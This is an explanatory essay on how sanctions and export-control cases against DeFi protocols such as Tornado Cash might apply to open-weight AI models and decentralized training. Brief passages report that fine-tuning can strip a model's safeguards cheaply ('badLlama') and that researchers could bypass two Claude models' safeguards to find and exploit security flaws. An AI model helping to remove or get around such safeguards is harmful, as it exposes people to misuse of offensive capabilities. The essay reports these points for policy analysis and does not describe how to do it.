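# What decentralized finance enforcement cases imply for open-weight models and decentralized AI training

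## Smart contracts, DAOs, open weights and shared training runs: who controls what

Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of financial services, mostly trading and lending, that run as programs on public blockchains instead of through a bank or broker. Starting in 2022, authorities in the United States and the Netherlands tried to apply sanctions, commodities law and criminal law to some of these programs, and to people who had written them or voted on how they worked. The best-known target was Tornado Cash, a mixer, which breaks the visible link between the sender and receiver of cryptocurrency.

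Artificial intelligence also has software that no company runs. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and use. Other groups train models on computing power that many independent people contribute. Whether the DeFi cases are a guide to AI depends heavily on control, meaning who can change a system, who can stop it, who can see its users and who earns from it.

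### An exchange that nobody can switch off

A blockchain is a shared ledger. It groups transactions into blocks and links each full block to the one before it, and many computers hold copies, which makes old entries nearly impossible to alter (Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon, 2026, *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and the Anti-Money Laundering Challenge*). Ethereum, the blockchain on which much of DeFi runs, stores programs as well as payments. A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain and runs when someone sends it a transaction. It need not be a contract in the legal sense.

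The Ethereum project's guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, compares a smart contract to a vending machine, an analogy from Nick Szabo, who coined the term. Money and a selection go in and a snack comes out, with no shopkeeper involved. The guide's example contract, a couple of dozen lines of code, sells cupcakes for one ether each (ether is Ethereum's currency). The account that put the contract on the blockchain is its owner, and only the owner can refill it. But the code gives the owner no function for changing the price, pausing sales or withdrawing the ether that customers have paid. The owner can stop sales only by letting the cupcakes run out. Real contracts are much longer, but finding out who controls them also means checking which functions exist and which accounts may call them.

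An immutable contract is a smart contract that nobody, including its authors, can change or switch off. A protocol is a set of smart contracts that together provide a financial service. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a protocol built largely from immutable contracts.

Uniswap lets people trade with pools of assets, whereas an ordinary stock exchange matches buyers' orders with sellers'. Each pool holds two assets, traders swap one for the other, and the price moves as the balances change. The older pools set the price by keeping the product of the two balances constant. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 300,000 dollar tokens, a product of 30 million, and a trader pays in 1 ether. The pool now has 101 ether, so (leaving fees aside) it must end up with 30,000,000 ÷ 101, or about 297,030 dollar tokens, and it pays out the difference, about 2,970. The price for the next trader falls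 from 3,000 to about 2,941. Anyone can trade, open a new pool, or become a liquidity provider by putting assets into a pool and collecting a share of the trading fees. Nobody can pause the contracts, reverse a trade or change how the pools behave, and the contracts will keep working for as long as Ethereum does.

Few people write raw transactions by hand, though. Most reach a protocol through a front end, a website or app that identifiable people normally run. Uniswap's main front end belongs to Uniswap Labs, the US company that develops the protocol. *Uniswap has blocked 253 crypto addresses related to stolen funds or sanctions*, a 2022 article in The Block, reported that the website sent each visitor's blockchain address to TRM Labs, an analytics firm, which gave it a risk level, and that Uniswap Labs decided how much risk to accept. The company also logs the addresses that use its site,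 according to its *Address Screening Guide*. But Uniswap Labs says that it controls access to the protocol only through its own app. Someone it blocks there can use a different front end or send a transaction straight to the contract.

### Votes, tokens and upgrades

Uniswap also has a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that governs a protocol or a treasury by voting with governance tokens. Members can trade these tokens like any other cryptocurrency. Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon put the number of DAOs at about fifty thousand in January 2025, with treasuries worth more than $30 billion. Some DAOs have no legal form, while others work alongside a foundation or a company, or register under a statute such as Wyoming's.

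Because nobody can change the exchange itself, holders of UNI, Uniswap's governance token, vote mostly on money. The Uniswap contracts contain a fee switch that only these holders can vote to turn on. For years it stayed off, and liquidity providers kept all of the trading fees. Uniswap Labs earned money by adding its own charge on its website and wallet. In November 2025, *UNIfication* (Adams, Ng and Walsh, 2025) proposed turning the switch on and cutting the company's charges to zero. Traders in the older version 2 pools would still pay 0.3%, but 0.05 percentage points of that would go to the protocol, which would use the money to "burn" (destroy) UNI and so shrink the supply. Labs would draw on a budget of 20 million UNI a year from the treasury. The proposal passed on Christmas Day with more than 125 million tokens in favor and 742 against (The Block, *Uniswap governance passes major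 'UNIfication' proposal*, 2025). According to Uniswap's current documentation, fees from every version of the protocol go into a holding contract, and people can collect them by burning UNI.

So "immutable" describes how the exchange operates, but one can infer little from it about who profits. It also applies to only part of the software. Aragon, which builds tools for DAOs, lists the pool contracts of versions 2, 3 and 4 as non-upgradeable but the voting contract as upgradeable by a vote. Version 4 adds "hooks", outside contracts that can customize a particular pool, so a version 4 pool's behavior depends partly on code outside the immutable core.

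Other protocols give their token holders far more power. Compound is a lending protocol in which depositors earn interest and borrowers post collateral worth more than they borrow. Code on a blockchain can't be edited once it is deployed, so Compound's users send their transactions to a proxy, a contract whose address never changes and which passes each request to a separate contract containing the working code. To upgrade the protocol, holders of the COMP token vote, a timelock contract imposes a delay, a new working contract goes onto the blockchain, and the proxy starts pointing to it. The new code then applies to every user, including any who voted against it or didn't know about the vote.

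Compound's *Governance* documentation also describes an emergency control called the "pause guardian", an address that can halt deposits, transfers and withdrawals without waiting for a vote. The address is a multisig, a wallet that acts only when a set number of its key holders sign. Holders of the COMP token choose the guardian, and they can also vote to withdraw the protocol's reserves to any address. The documentation warns that if they passed a malicious proposal, it could give an attacker permission to move every token out of the lending contract, including users' deposits.

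Aave, a larger lending protocol, spreads these powers more widely. Its published list of roles includes an emergency guardian that needs four of seven signatures to act, a separate group of nine that can veto a malicious vote if five members sign, and "stewards" who may adjust certain limits within set bounds. The list names most of the veto group's signers but gives only blockchain addresses for the seven emergency signers.

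*The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) counted 830,387 upgradeable contracts on two blockchains and found that only about 10% had ever been upgraded. Even so, a protocol whose token holders can change its code but never have is in a different position from one that nobody can change.

Voting power is also more concentrated than the word "community" suggests. Many holders never vote, and others assign their votes to a delegate, who may own few tokens. Delegates with many votes attract still more, partly because the main delegation website ranks them by voting power (Messias and Ide, 2025, *Fairness in Token Delegation*). By June 2025, when the paper's data end, Compound's token holders had carried out 317 proposals and Uniswap's only 59, roughly as expected given how much less Uniswap has to decide. Compound's 393 proposals in total had drawn 16,812 votes, or about 43 each. One vote can carry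 many people's tokens, so more than 43 people may have had a say, but that is still a small number of accounts to steer a bank-like business.

### What publishing weights hands over

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without going through the company that made it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change its behavior. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the examples of a model retrained on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics and "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without the original safeguards. According to the paper, a determined person could remove such safeguards for under $200.

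The releaser, the person or organization that publishes the weights, usually withholds a good deal else. Meta, for example, did not publish the data on which it trained Llama. Without the data, the same authors argue, outsiders can adjust a model but cannot rebuild it, so they still depend on the releaser for its successor. *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), their later article, divides an AI system into eight components, of which "open-weight" describes one. The others include computing power, data, source code and system prompts, and each component can be open or closed to a different degree.

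Once the files are out, a releaser can still publish a better version, but unlike an upgrade at Compound, this leaves the old copies unchanged, and their holders may ignore the new one. The releaser can also attach licence terms. The licence for Llama 3.2, for instance, barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model without Meta's permission, and it listed forbidden uses. A licence gives the releaser a legal claim against someone who breaks it but does not stop the software from running. Finally, the releaser can offer the model as a hosted service on its own machines, where it can see its customers, refuse some of them and filter the model's output. Much like Uniswap's website, the hosted service is convenient and most casual users may prefer it, but anyone it turns away can use the model without it.

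More importantly, a releaser cannot withdraw every copy, monitor how people use the copies or make sure that the safeguards stay in place, as Dries Buytaert (2026) writes in *Responsibility follows control*. Buytaert, who founded the open-source project Drupal, favors open weights, so this is a concession. Nobel and colleagues add that a releaser cannot patch the copies either. A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face can take down a listing, but by then other people have the files.

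### Training on other people's machines

Training sets a model's weights. The model processes data in batches, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers split the work across many. In data parallelism, several copies of the model train at once, each on its own share of the data. Each copy updates its own weights, and then the copies synchronize by combining their updates, so that they all continue from the same weights.

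Synchronizing copies of a model during training used to require very fast connections inside a single cluster of chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer algorithms reduce the communication needed between copies, often by a factor of as much as 500, which makes training over ordinary internet connections feasible. In a 2024 training run for a model called INTELLECT-1, the copies synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

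Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and companies do it largely because single sites lack enough electric power. In decentralized training, many independent contributors supply the computing power, ideally with no central coordinator. Both rely on the same algorithms, so telling them apart requires knowing who is in charge of the run, not only where the hardware is.

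That can be hard to answer, because a run can have a center in more than one sense. All the copies may synchronize through a single server, or an organization may assign the work, watch the machines and manage the resources, even if it owns none of them. A true peer-to-peer run would have neither. New machines would join without anyone's approval, other machines would check their work through cryptographic proofs, and the network would reorganize and continue if one dropped out. Kryś and colleagues wrote that, as of July 2025, no training protocol had become fully decentralized. They nonetheless class INTELLECT-1 as decentralized, because it had many contributors and locations. This looser usage is the practical one, but a run called "decentralized" may well have a coordinator that can be identified and located.

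### The four cases side by side

| | Immutable contract (a Uniswap pool) | Upgradable protocol (Compound) | Open-weight release | Decentralized training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can change it?** | Nobody. UNI holders can adjust the protocol's share of fees, within limits. | COMP holders, by vote, for all users at once. | Each holder can change their own copy. The releaser can change nobody else's. | The coordinator, if there is one. Otherwise the contributors, by running different software. |
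| **Who can stop it?** | Nobody, while the blockchain runs. A front end can turn users away from its own site. | The pause guardian or a vote. | Whoever runs a copy can stop that copy. Nobody can stop them all. | The coordinator, if there is one. Otherwise only contributors leaving in large numbers. |
| **Who can see its users?** | Everyone can see addresses and transactions, but not names. | The same. | Nobody can see private use. A hosting company can see its own customers. | A coordinator can see the machines that take part. Nobody can yet see who will use the finished model. |
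| **Who earns from it?** | Liquidity providers and, since the 2025 vote, UNI holders indirectly. | Depositors, through interest. Token holders control the reserves. | The releaser, through hosting or licences, and anyone else who sells access. | It depends on the project. The usual stated aim is a collectively owned model. |

A contract and a model differ most in what it takes to run them. Ethereum's computers execute any contract on the ledger at any user's request, for a fee, so nobody has to decide to keep a particular contract such as Uniswap running. A model's weights are a file that does nothing until someone loads it onto hardware and pays for the electricity. A small model may need only a laptop, which leaves an authority very little to control. Kryś and colleagues note that serving a large model to many people takes specialized chips, typically in big clusters, at a price most actors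 can't afford. The owners of those clusters can refuse a customer, whereas a deployed contract depends on no such supplier except the blockchain itself.

The use of a smart contract is easier to observe than the use of an open-weight model. Anyone can list every address that has ever traded with a Uniswap pool, and investigators can follow the money from there, though linking an address to a name takes further work. Running a downloaded model at home leaves no public record. An authority may therefore know a great deal about the misuse of a contract it cannot stop, but not learn that a model has been misused until the harm appears elsewhere.

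A training run is more fragile than a smart contract or a published model. It needs chips, power and bandwidth throughout, and it ends if enough contributors leave, though the loss of any one may not matter. The developers of an immutable contract, by contrast, may have finished their work years ago. Kryś and colleagues estimate that startups in the field had raised around $145 million by mid-2025, so companies and investors are behind much of the activity. The run depends on its contributors only until training ends. Under data parallelism, their machines already hold copies of the model during training, and once the finished weights are public, no participant can withdraw them.

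## The sanctions on Tornado Cash and the ruling that ended them

Tornado Cash had an immutable core, as Uniswap does, along with parts that people could still change or switch off. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned all of it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Treasury had no power to block the immutable core, because nobody could own it.

### How the mixer worked

Ethereum's ledger is public, so anyone who learns which address belongs to a person can see that person's other payments. Some people have good reasons to avoid this. The appeals court's opinion, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), describes one user who gave money to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift. Another learned that someone had linked his cryptocurrency to his physical address.

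Tornado Cash hid the link between payments by pooling deposits in smart contracts, each of which accepted deposits of only one size, such as 100 ether. If users could have deposited any amount, someone who paid in 73.4 ether and withdrew 73.4 the next day would have been easy to spot. Because every deposit in a pool was the same size, a withdrawal could belong to anyone with money in it. A lone depositor had no privacy, but with thousands of depositors, an observer's guess about who had made a withdrawal was nearly worthless.

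To deposit ether, the user's software generated a secret "note" and sent the ether to the pool with a scrambled version of the note that nobody could reverse. The pool contract added the scrambled version to a public list. The user could withdraw later, perhaps after weeks and from a new address, by showing that they held a note matching some entry on the list. The software did this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user knows a valid note without showing which one, because revealing the note would have identified their deposit. The software also sent a kind of serial number derived from the note, which the contract recorded so that it could refuse the same note a second time. The contract checked the proof and paid out with no human involved. Judge Don Willett, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, calls the note a password, which is close enough for the legal argument.

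A new address has no ether to pay gas, the fee Ethereum charges for each transaction. Sending some there first would create the link that the user wanted to avoid. So third parties called relayers submitted the withdrawal, paid the gas, and deducted the gas and their own fee from the amount withdrawn. In Willett's simplified example, a user withdraws 100 ether, the gas costs 1, the relayer keeps 2, and 97 arrive. A relayer never held the user's money, because the contract would send it only to the address the user had chosen. Relayers were optional, but about 84% of transactions used one, according to Treasury's evidence.

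At first the developers could change the pools' code. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony," in which more than 1,100 participants helped generate the random parameters behind the proofs so that no single person could forge a withdrawal. The developers then gave up their remaining control, and at least twenty contracts, including the pools, became immutable.

They announced a DAO and its governance token, TORN, only after that. The DAO could start new projects and adjust some optional features, but it could not change the pools. Relayers had to put up TORN to join a registry, a separate contract that could still be changed. For most relayed withdrawals, the registry charged the relayer a fee and passed it on to people who had locked their TORN in the DAO's voting contract, which most holders never did. The website tornado.cash gave users an ordinary interface to the whole system.

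### What Treasury sanctioned

OFAC, the Treasury office that administers economic sanctions, put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list on August 8, 2022. It had listed another mixer, Blender.io, that May, but according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), this was the first time OFAC had designated a software protocol rather than an entity. The listing covered the website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, at least twenty of them immutable. Americans could no longer deal with them without OFAC's permission.

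The Treasury Department announced the listing in *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), which said that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. More than $455 million of that came from a theft by the Lazarus Group, a hacking group that works for the North Korean state. Treasury also listed $96 million from the hack of Harmony Bridge and $7.8 million from the hack of Nomad, another service. Those three sums total about $559 million, which is a reason to be cautious about the $7 billion figure. Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the funds sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to money laundering. If Tornado Cash was at all typical, $7 billion looks more like its total turnover than the criminal part of it, though laundering more than $455 million for North Korea, a sanctioned state with a weapons program, is still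 serious.

Three months later OFAC withdrew the designation and issued a new one, which covered 53 Ethereum addresses and added a second legal basis, an executive order on North Korea. According to the supporting memorandum, the main address behind a theft of more than $600 million sent 2,001 ether to a second address, which then sent 2,000 of them to Tornado Cash in batches of 100. OFAC argued that Tornado Cash was an organization made up of founders, developers and a DAO, and that it had given material support to the thieves. OFAC never claimed that North Korea owned or controlled the software. It did not sanction any of the organization's members individually at that point, and it told the public that they could still read and discuss the code.

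### A foreign person, property, and an interest in it

Six users sued, arguing mainly that Treasury had exceeded its powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind most US sanctions. Once the President has declared a national emergency, IEEPA allows the government to block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Treasury therefore had to establish that Tornado Cash was a foreign person or entity, that the smart contracts were property, and that the entity had an interest in them. The users could win by defeating any one of these claims.

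In August 2023 Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas rejected all of the plaintiffs' arguments and ruled for Treasury in an *Order* (2023). OFAC's regulations define a "person" to include an association, and Pitman gave that word its dictionary meaning of people who have combined for a common purpose. He found that the founders, developers and DAO fit this meaning because they had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and set the terms on which relayers earned money. The plaintiffs objected that this made anyone who owned TORN a member of the DAO, even without agreeing to anything. Pitman answered that a corporation exists even if many of its stockholders never vote.

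Pitman relied on the definition of property in the same regulations, a long list that includes "contracts of any nature whatsoever". He considered a smart contract to be a unilateral contract in the form of code. A unilateral contract is an open offer that someone accepts by doing something, like a reward for finding a lost dog. The plaintiffs had compared smart contracts to vending machines, and Pitman used the comparison against them, since a vending machine is also an open offer of this kind.

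Pitman found that the DAO had a property interest in the smart contracts because they brought it a steady income through relayers' fees. An appeals court had earlier held that Hamas had an interest in the assets of a charity that raised money for it. The plaintiffs argued that an electric company profits from hot weather but has no property interest in it. Pitman answered that the company does own its equipment, and that the smart contracts were more like the equipment.

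Pitman applied a standard of review that strongly favored the government, asking only whether OFAC's reading was "plainly inconsistent" with its own regulations. In June 2024, while the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* and ended the general practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The appeals judges now had to look for the best reading of IEEPA rather than accept a permissible one.

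### Why the appeals court disagreed

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed Pitman on November 26, 2024. Willett, writing for a panel of three, decided the case on the question of property alone. IEEPA does not define the word, so he turned to dictionaries from around 1977, which defined property as something a person can own. Ownership does not require total control, he wrote, but it requires some, and its most important part is the right to keep other people out.

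Nobody had that right over the pools. The developers had given it up in 2020, the DAO never had it, and Treasury could not acquire it by putting the contracts on a list. The pools kept running after the designation, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. The designation also meant that a stranger could expose an American to liability by sending them ether through Tornado Cash, since ether can be sent without the recipient's consent.

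Willett concluded that OFAC's own list of kinds of property did not change the result. Bank deposits, ships, mortgages and patents are all things that people can own, and he reasoned that the broad phrases in the list, such as "any other property", also had to refer to things that can be owned.

Treasury next argued that the pools were contracts. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties. When a mixer has an operator, customers can contract with that person to accept their deposits and mix them, but a user of the Tornado Cash pools dealt only with software. Even if the developers had once made an offer to the public, they had revoked it by making the pools immutable. They could no longer control the pools, whereas the vending machine's owner can restock, unplug or scrap it, and the owner of the cupcake contract in Ethereum's own guide could at least stop refilling it.

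Willett concluded that the pools were not a service, because he read "service" as human effort for someone else's benefit and the pools involved none. He considered them a tool that people use in providing a service. Even if they were a service, owning the right to a service doesn't mean owning its provider. A person may own the right to have their trash collected, for example, but not own the collector.

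Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett read the evidence differently from Pitman. He wrote that profit might show an interest in something, but that the thing must first be property. The pools also paid nobody. The relayers' fees came through the registry, which people could still change, and went to individual token holders. Treasury had not shown that any of those holders were foreign, or that Tornado Cash as an organization received anything.

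The judges accepted that North Korea was laundering money to pay for weapons and that a 1977 statute might have gaps, but they left it to Congress to fix the statute.

### How the case ended

Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, instead of taking the case to the Supreme Court. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that day that the administration was still "deeply concerned" about North Korean hacking, as Axios reported in *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025). Government lawyers also filed a *Notice* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) that day telling Pitman the case was now moot.

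A court dismisses a moot case without a judgment, so dismissal would have left Treasury free to impose the same sanctions again. The plaintiffs objected within days, according to the law firm Paul Hastings in *A Whirlwind of Change*, and Pitman agreed with them. He noted that Treasury had described the delisting as discretionary and had not said it would refrain from sanctioning Tornado Cash in future. On April 28, 2025, he declared the designation unlawful, as MLex reported in *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025). His order, quoted in Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*, set the designation aside and permanently barred the government from enforcing it.

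Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group in Washington, and several users filed a similar suit in Florida in October 2022, also arguing that Treasury had exceeded its authority under IEEPA. The judge ruled for Treasury in October 2023, and Coin Center appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. After the delisting, both sides asked the appeals court to end the case, and in July 2025 it vacated the Florida ruling and sent the case back for dismissal. The Eleventh Circuit therefore never said whether it agreed with the Fifth Circuit. *Van Loon* binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, though judges elsewhere may find it persuasive.

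### What Treasury can still sanction

Pitman's final order covered the whole designation, including the website and the changeable contracts, but the reasoning behind it is much narrower. It depends on the contracts being immutable, and Willett said that people can own some smart contracts because their developers can disconnect them. Treasury's lawyers pointed out this limit in March 2025, as Paul Hastings noted. A protocol like Compound, whose token holders can replace its code, therefore gets little protection from the ruling. Bloomberg Law warned in *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* that developers could expose themselves to sanctions by complying with DAO legislation that requires contracts to be amendable.

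Tokens are an easier case for the government than code. People buy, sell and hold TORN, so it is hard to see how it could not be property, and the dispute would be over whether a foreign person had an interest in it. Stolen ether is also an easier case. The Lazarus Group was sanctioned before Tornado Cash was, and nothing in *Van Loon* suggests that the group's money stops being its property when it enters a pool. In practice, though, the government can't make the pool hold the money.

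Someone controls a front end's domain name and pays for its hosting, so the argument about ownerless code does not apply to it. Treasury would still have to show a foreign interest and, if it again targeted Tornado Cash as an organization, that there was an entity to sanction. Willett expressly took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in the pools, so the higher court has neither endorsed nor rejected Pitman's views on those questions.

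Treasury can also sanction people by name, since a human being is a "person" under any reading of the statute. It sanctioned Roman Semenov, one of the developers, in August 2023 and left him on the list when it removed the software, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The ruling also did not end the criminal case against his colleague Roman Storm, even though the charges included sanctions violations as well as money laundering.

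Some of Treasury's other powers do not depend on property. In 2023 its financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, proposed requiring banks and other financial institutions to record and report transactions involving mixers. The proposal treats mixing as a suspect class of transactions, so it would apply whether or not anyone owns the mixer. In July 2025 a presidential working group recommended that Treasury consider its next steps on the proposal.

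### A loophole or a proper limit

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, calls the result the "Tornado Cash loophole". Her staff's paper, *National Security Advisory* (Warren), objects that Treasury can no longer sanction the mixer even when it knows who is using it. The paper cites a $285 million theft in spring 2026 in which suspected North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to help finance their preparations.

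A further criticism of *Van Loon* is that it lets developers put a tool beyond the reach of IEEPA by giving up the keys that control it, even if the tool goes on serving the same customers in the same way. Willett's point that the pools kept running also proves less than it seems to, because sanctions work mainly by forbidding Americans to deal with a target. A bank in Pyongyang stays open after OFAC lists it. Warren's staff say that the sanctions cut activity on Tornado Cash by 60%, so the prohibition evidently had some effect even though nobody could stop the code. The argument about revocation is also rather strained, because customers can't accept an offer once it has been revoked, whereas anyone who used the pools after 2020 got exactly what the developers had advertised.

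But the ruling's defenders have a good answer to most of this. Blocking the Pyongyang bank's assets takes something from its owner, but when there is no owner, the burden falls on the users. Nobody had accused the six users who sued of a crime. Peter Van Valkenburgh, who heads Coin Center, made a practical argument in comments reported by The Rage, saying that sanctioning an immutable contract "won't work and would only ban Americans from using good privacy tools." The 60% fall is evidence against his claim that sanctions won't work, but his point about Americans is harder to dismiss, because North Korean hackers do not obey OFAC. The property-law blog inversecondemnation accepted the court's conclusion but doubted that such software fits any traditional idea of property. That seems about right. Willett's reading of "property" is sound and was enough to decide the case, though his treatment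 of contracts is less sound.

Congress can change this result, and some senators have tried. Senator Jack Reed filed an amendment that would let the government sanction smart contracts whether or not anyone owns or can modify them, as Bankless reported in *Democrats File Anti-DeFi Amendments to Clarity Act*. The amendment was to the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a broad set of rules for cryptocurrency markets. The Senate Banking Committee advanced the bill on May 14, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Senate Banking Committee Advances Crypto Market Structure Bill* (2026). In a Senate Banking Committee statement (2026) that day, the bill's critics complained that it left the loophole open. Republicans had produced a new text by July 22, which Senator Warren also attacked in *Senator Warren Statement on New Text of the Clarity Act* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

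Treasury has not asked for the power back. Its March 2026 *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2026) acknowledges that North Korean hackers are adept at using mixers and that law-abiding people use them for privacy. On DeFi, it recommends that Congress specify which participants should have duties to prevent money laundering, and give Treasury a new power over certain transfers of funds linked to laundering abroad. None of its recommendations on DeFi would amend IEEPA.

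## Could sanctions and export controls reach published model weights?

The decision in *Van Loon* depended on the fact that nobody owned the Tornado Cash pools. Every copy of a model's weights, however, is stored on a disk that somebody owns, so a person who has downloaded a model has only a weak argument that the file is not property. They are better protected by IEEPA's separate requirement that a foreigner have an interest in the property, and by the exceptions that Congress and the Commerce Department wrote for published material.

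### Whose property is a copy of a model?

Suppose Treasury wanted to block the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. The copies on DeepSeek's own servers easily pass Willett's test because DeepSeek can keep everyone else out, charge for access or delete the files. If Treasury put the company on its sanctions list, Americans could no longer pay for its hosted service or sign contracts with it, even though the product is software. IEEPA would be much harder to apply to an American developer, since Treasury would first have to find a foreign interest in the company's weights.

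A developer that publishes weights under a licence with conditions also keeps property, though that property is a set of legal rights more than the file. If a Chinese developer required very large companies to ask for permission, as Meta did with Llama 3.2, its right to refuse or charge a fee would be an asset, and any company that accepted the terms would have a contract with it. OFAC's regulations count contracts as property, and such a contract has the second party that Willett found missing from the pools. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, because a training program rather than a person sets the numbers, but a licence may still bind someone who agreed to it.

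The hard case is a copy held by someone with no ties to the developer, under a licence with few conditions. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell it as long as they keep a short copyright notice. An American startup that downloaded R1 has complete control of its own copy. The dispute would be over whether DeepSeek still has an interest in that copy.

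The government could point out that IEEPA covers "any interest" and that OFAC defines an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". The MIT licence permits use of a work without transferring the copyright, so DeepSeek arguably keeps an interest in R1. It also gains from wide use, because people who have built on R1 are likely customers for its hosted service. Pitman accepted a fairly loose financial connection when he counted relayers' fees as an interest in the pools.

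The startup could answer that a novelist owns the copyright in a book but has no interest in the paperback on a reader's shelf. DeepSeek cannot take R1 back, find out what the startup does with it, or collect money from it. If a better reputation were enough, a foreign scientist would have an interest in every machine that used a published discovery. The startup seems to have the stronger argument, especially once it has fine-tuned the model into something of its own. But its argument would be weaker if the licence reserved fees or let the developer terminate it, and Willett's opinion does not settle the point.

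### Exceptions for published material

Even if Treasury could show a foreign interest, it would still face the Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988 and widened in 1994. The amendment bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

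Congress did not have model weights in mind when it wrote the 1994 text of IEEPA's exception for informational materials. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Commerce Department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, suggests that an AI model and its outputs are "arguably" informational materials. OFAC applies the exception to material that already exists, which favors published weights over a hosted model, whose answers do not exist until a customer asks for them. But people download weights to run them, not to read them, and a court could decide that they are closer to a machine than to a publication. Two federal judges relied on the exception in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from using IEEPA against TikTok. Their rulings concerned the videos and other material that people shared on the app, so they offer only modest help to someone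 defending the software itself.

Export controls have a separate exception for published material. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern sending goods, software and technology abroad or releasing them to foreign nationals. Under § 734.7, most unclassified software and technology fall outside the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restricting their further distribution, for example by posting them on a public website. Weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence fit this description well, but less so if the licence limits who may pass them on. If a foreign developer keeps more rights over its model, Treasury could more easily find that the developer has an interest in it, and users could find it harder to rely on § 734.7.

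The Berman Amendment is also the more durable of the two exceptions, because only Congress can change it. Commerce wrote § 734.7 and can rewrite it, within whatever limits the First Amendment sets. It has already done so once for a similar kind of file, with a 2020 rule that keeps certain computer files for making gun parts under export control even after someone has posted them online.

So far Commerce has chosen not to do the same to open weights. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the Biden administration's rule of January 2025 as the first to restrict exports of model weights. The rule covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing, but exempted open-weight models entirely. Nobody could send covered weights to China, Russia or other countries under an American arms embargo. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in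 the United States or one of 18 close allies could store them, in data centers that met strict security standards. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, so for the following year no rule aimed specifically at model weights, open or closed, was in effect.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends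 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce had sent such letters fairly often to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers, but it had never used one to shut out all foreigners.

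Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. On June 26 Lutnick let certain "trusted partners", organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30. Five Democratic senators described these events in an August letter and complained that the two sides had negotiated all of it out of public view (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

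The order's legal basis was thin. Commerce relied partly on § 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence agencies in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter applied equally to people with no connection to those agencies, such as a Canadian accountant. Commerce also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section fits better, but it is still unclear whether using a model over the internet exports anything.

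Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national within the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 customer sends a prompt and gets back an answer, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the company's servers. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is a theoretical chance of accessing the technology. According to Mayer Brown, BIS concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

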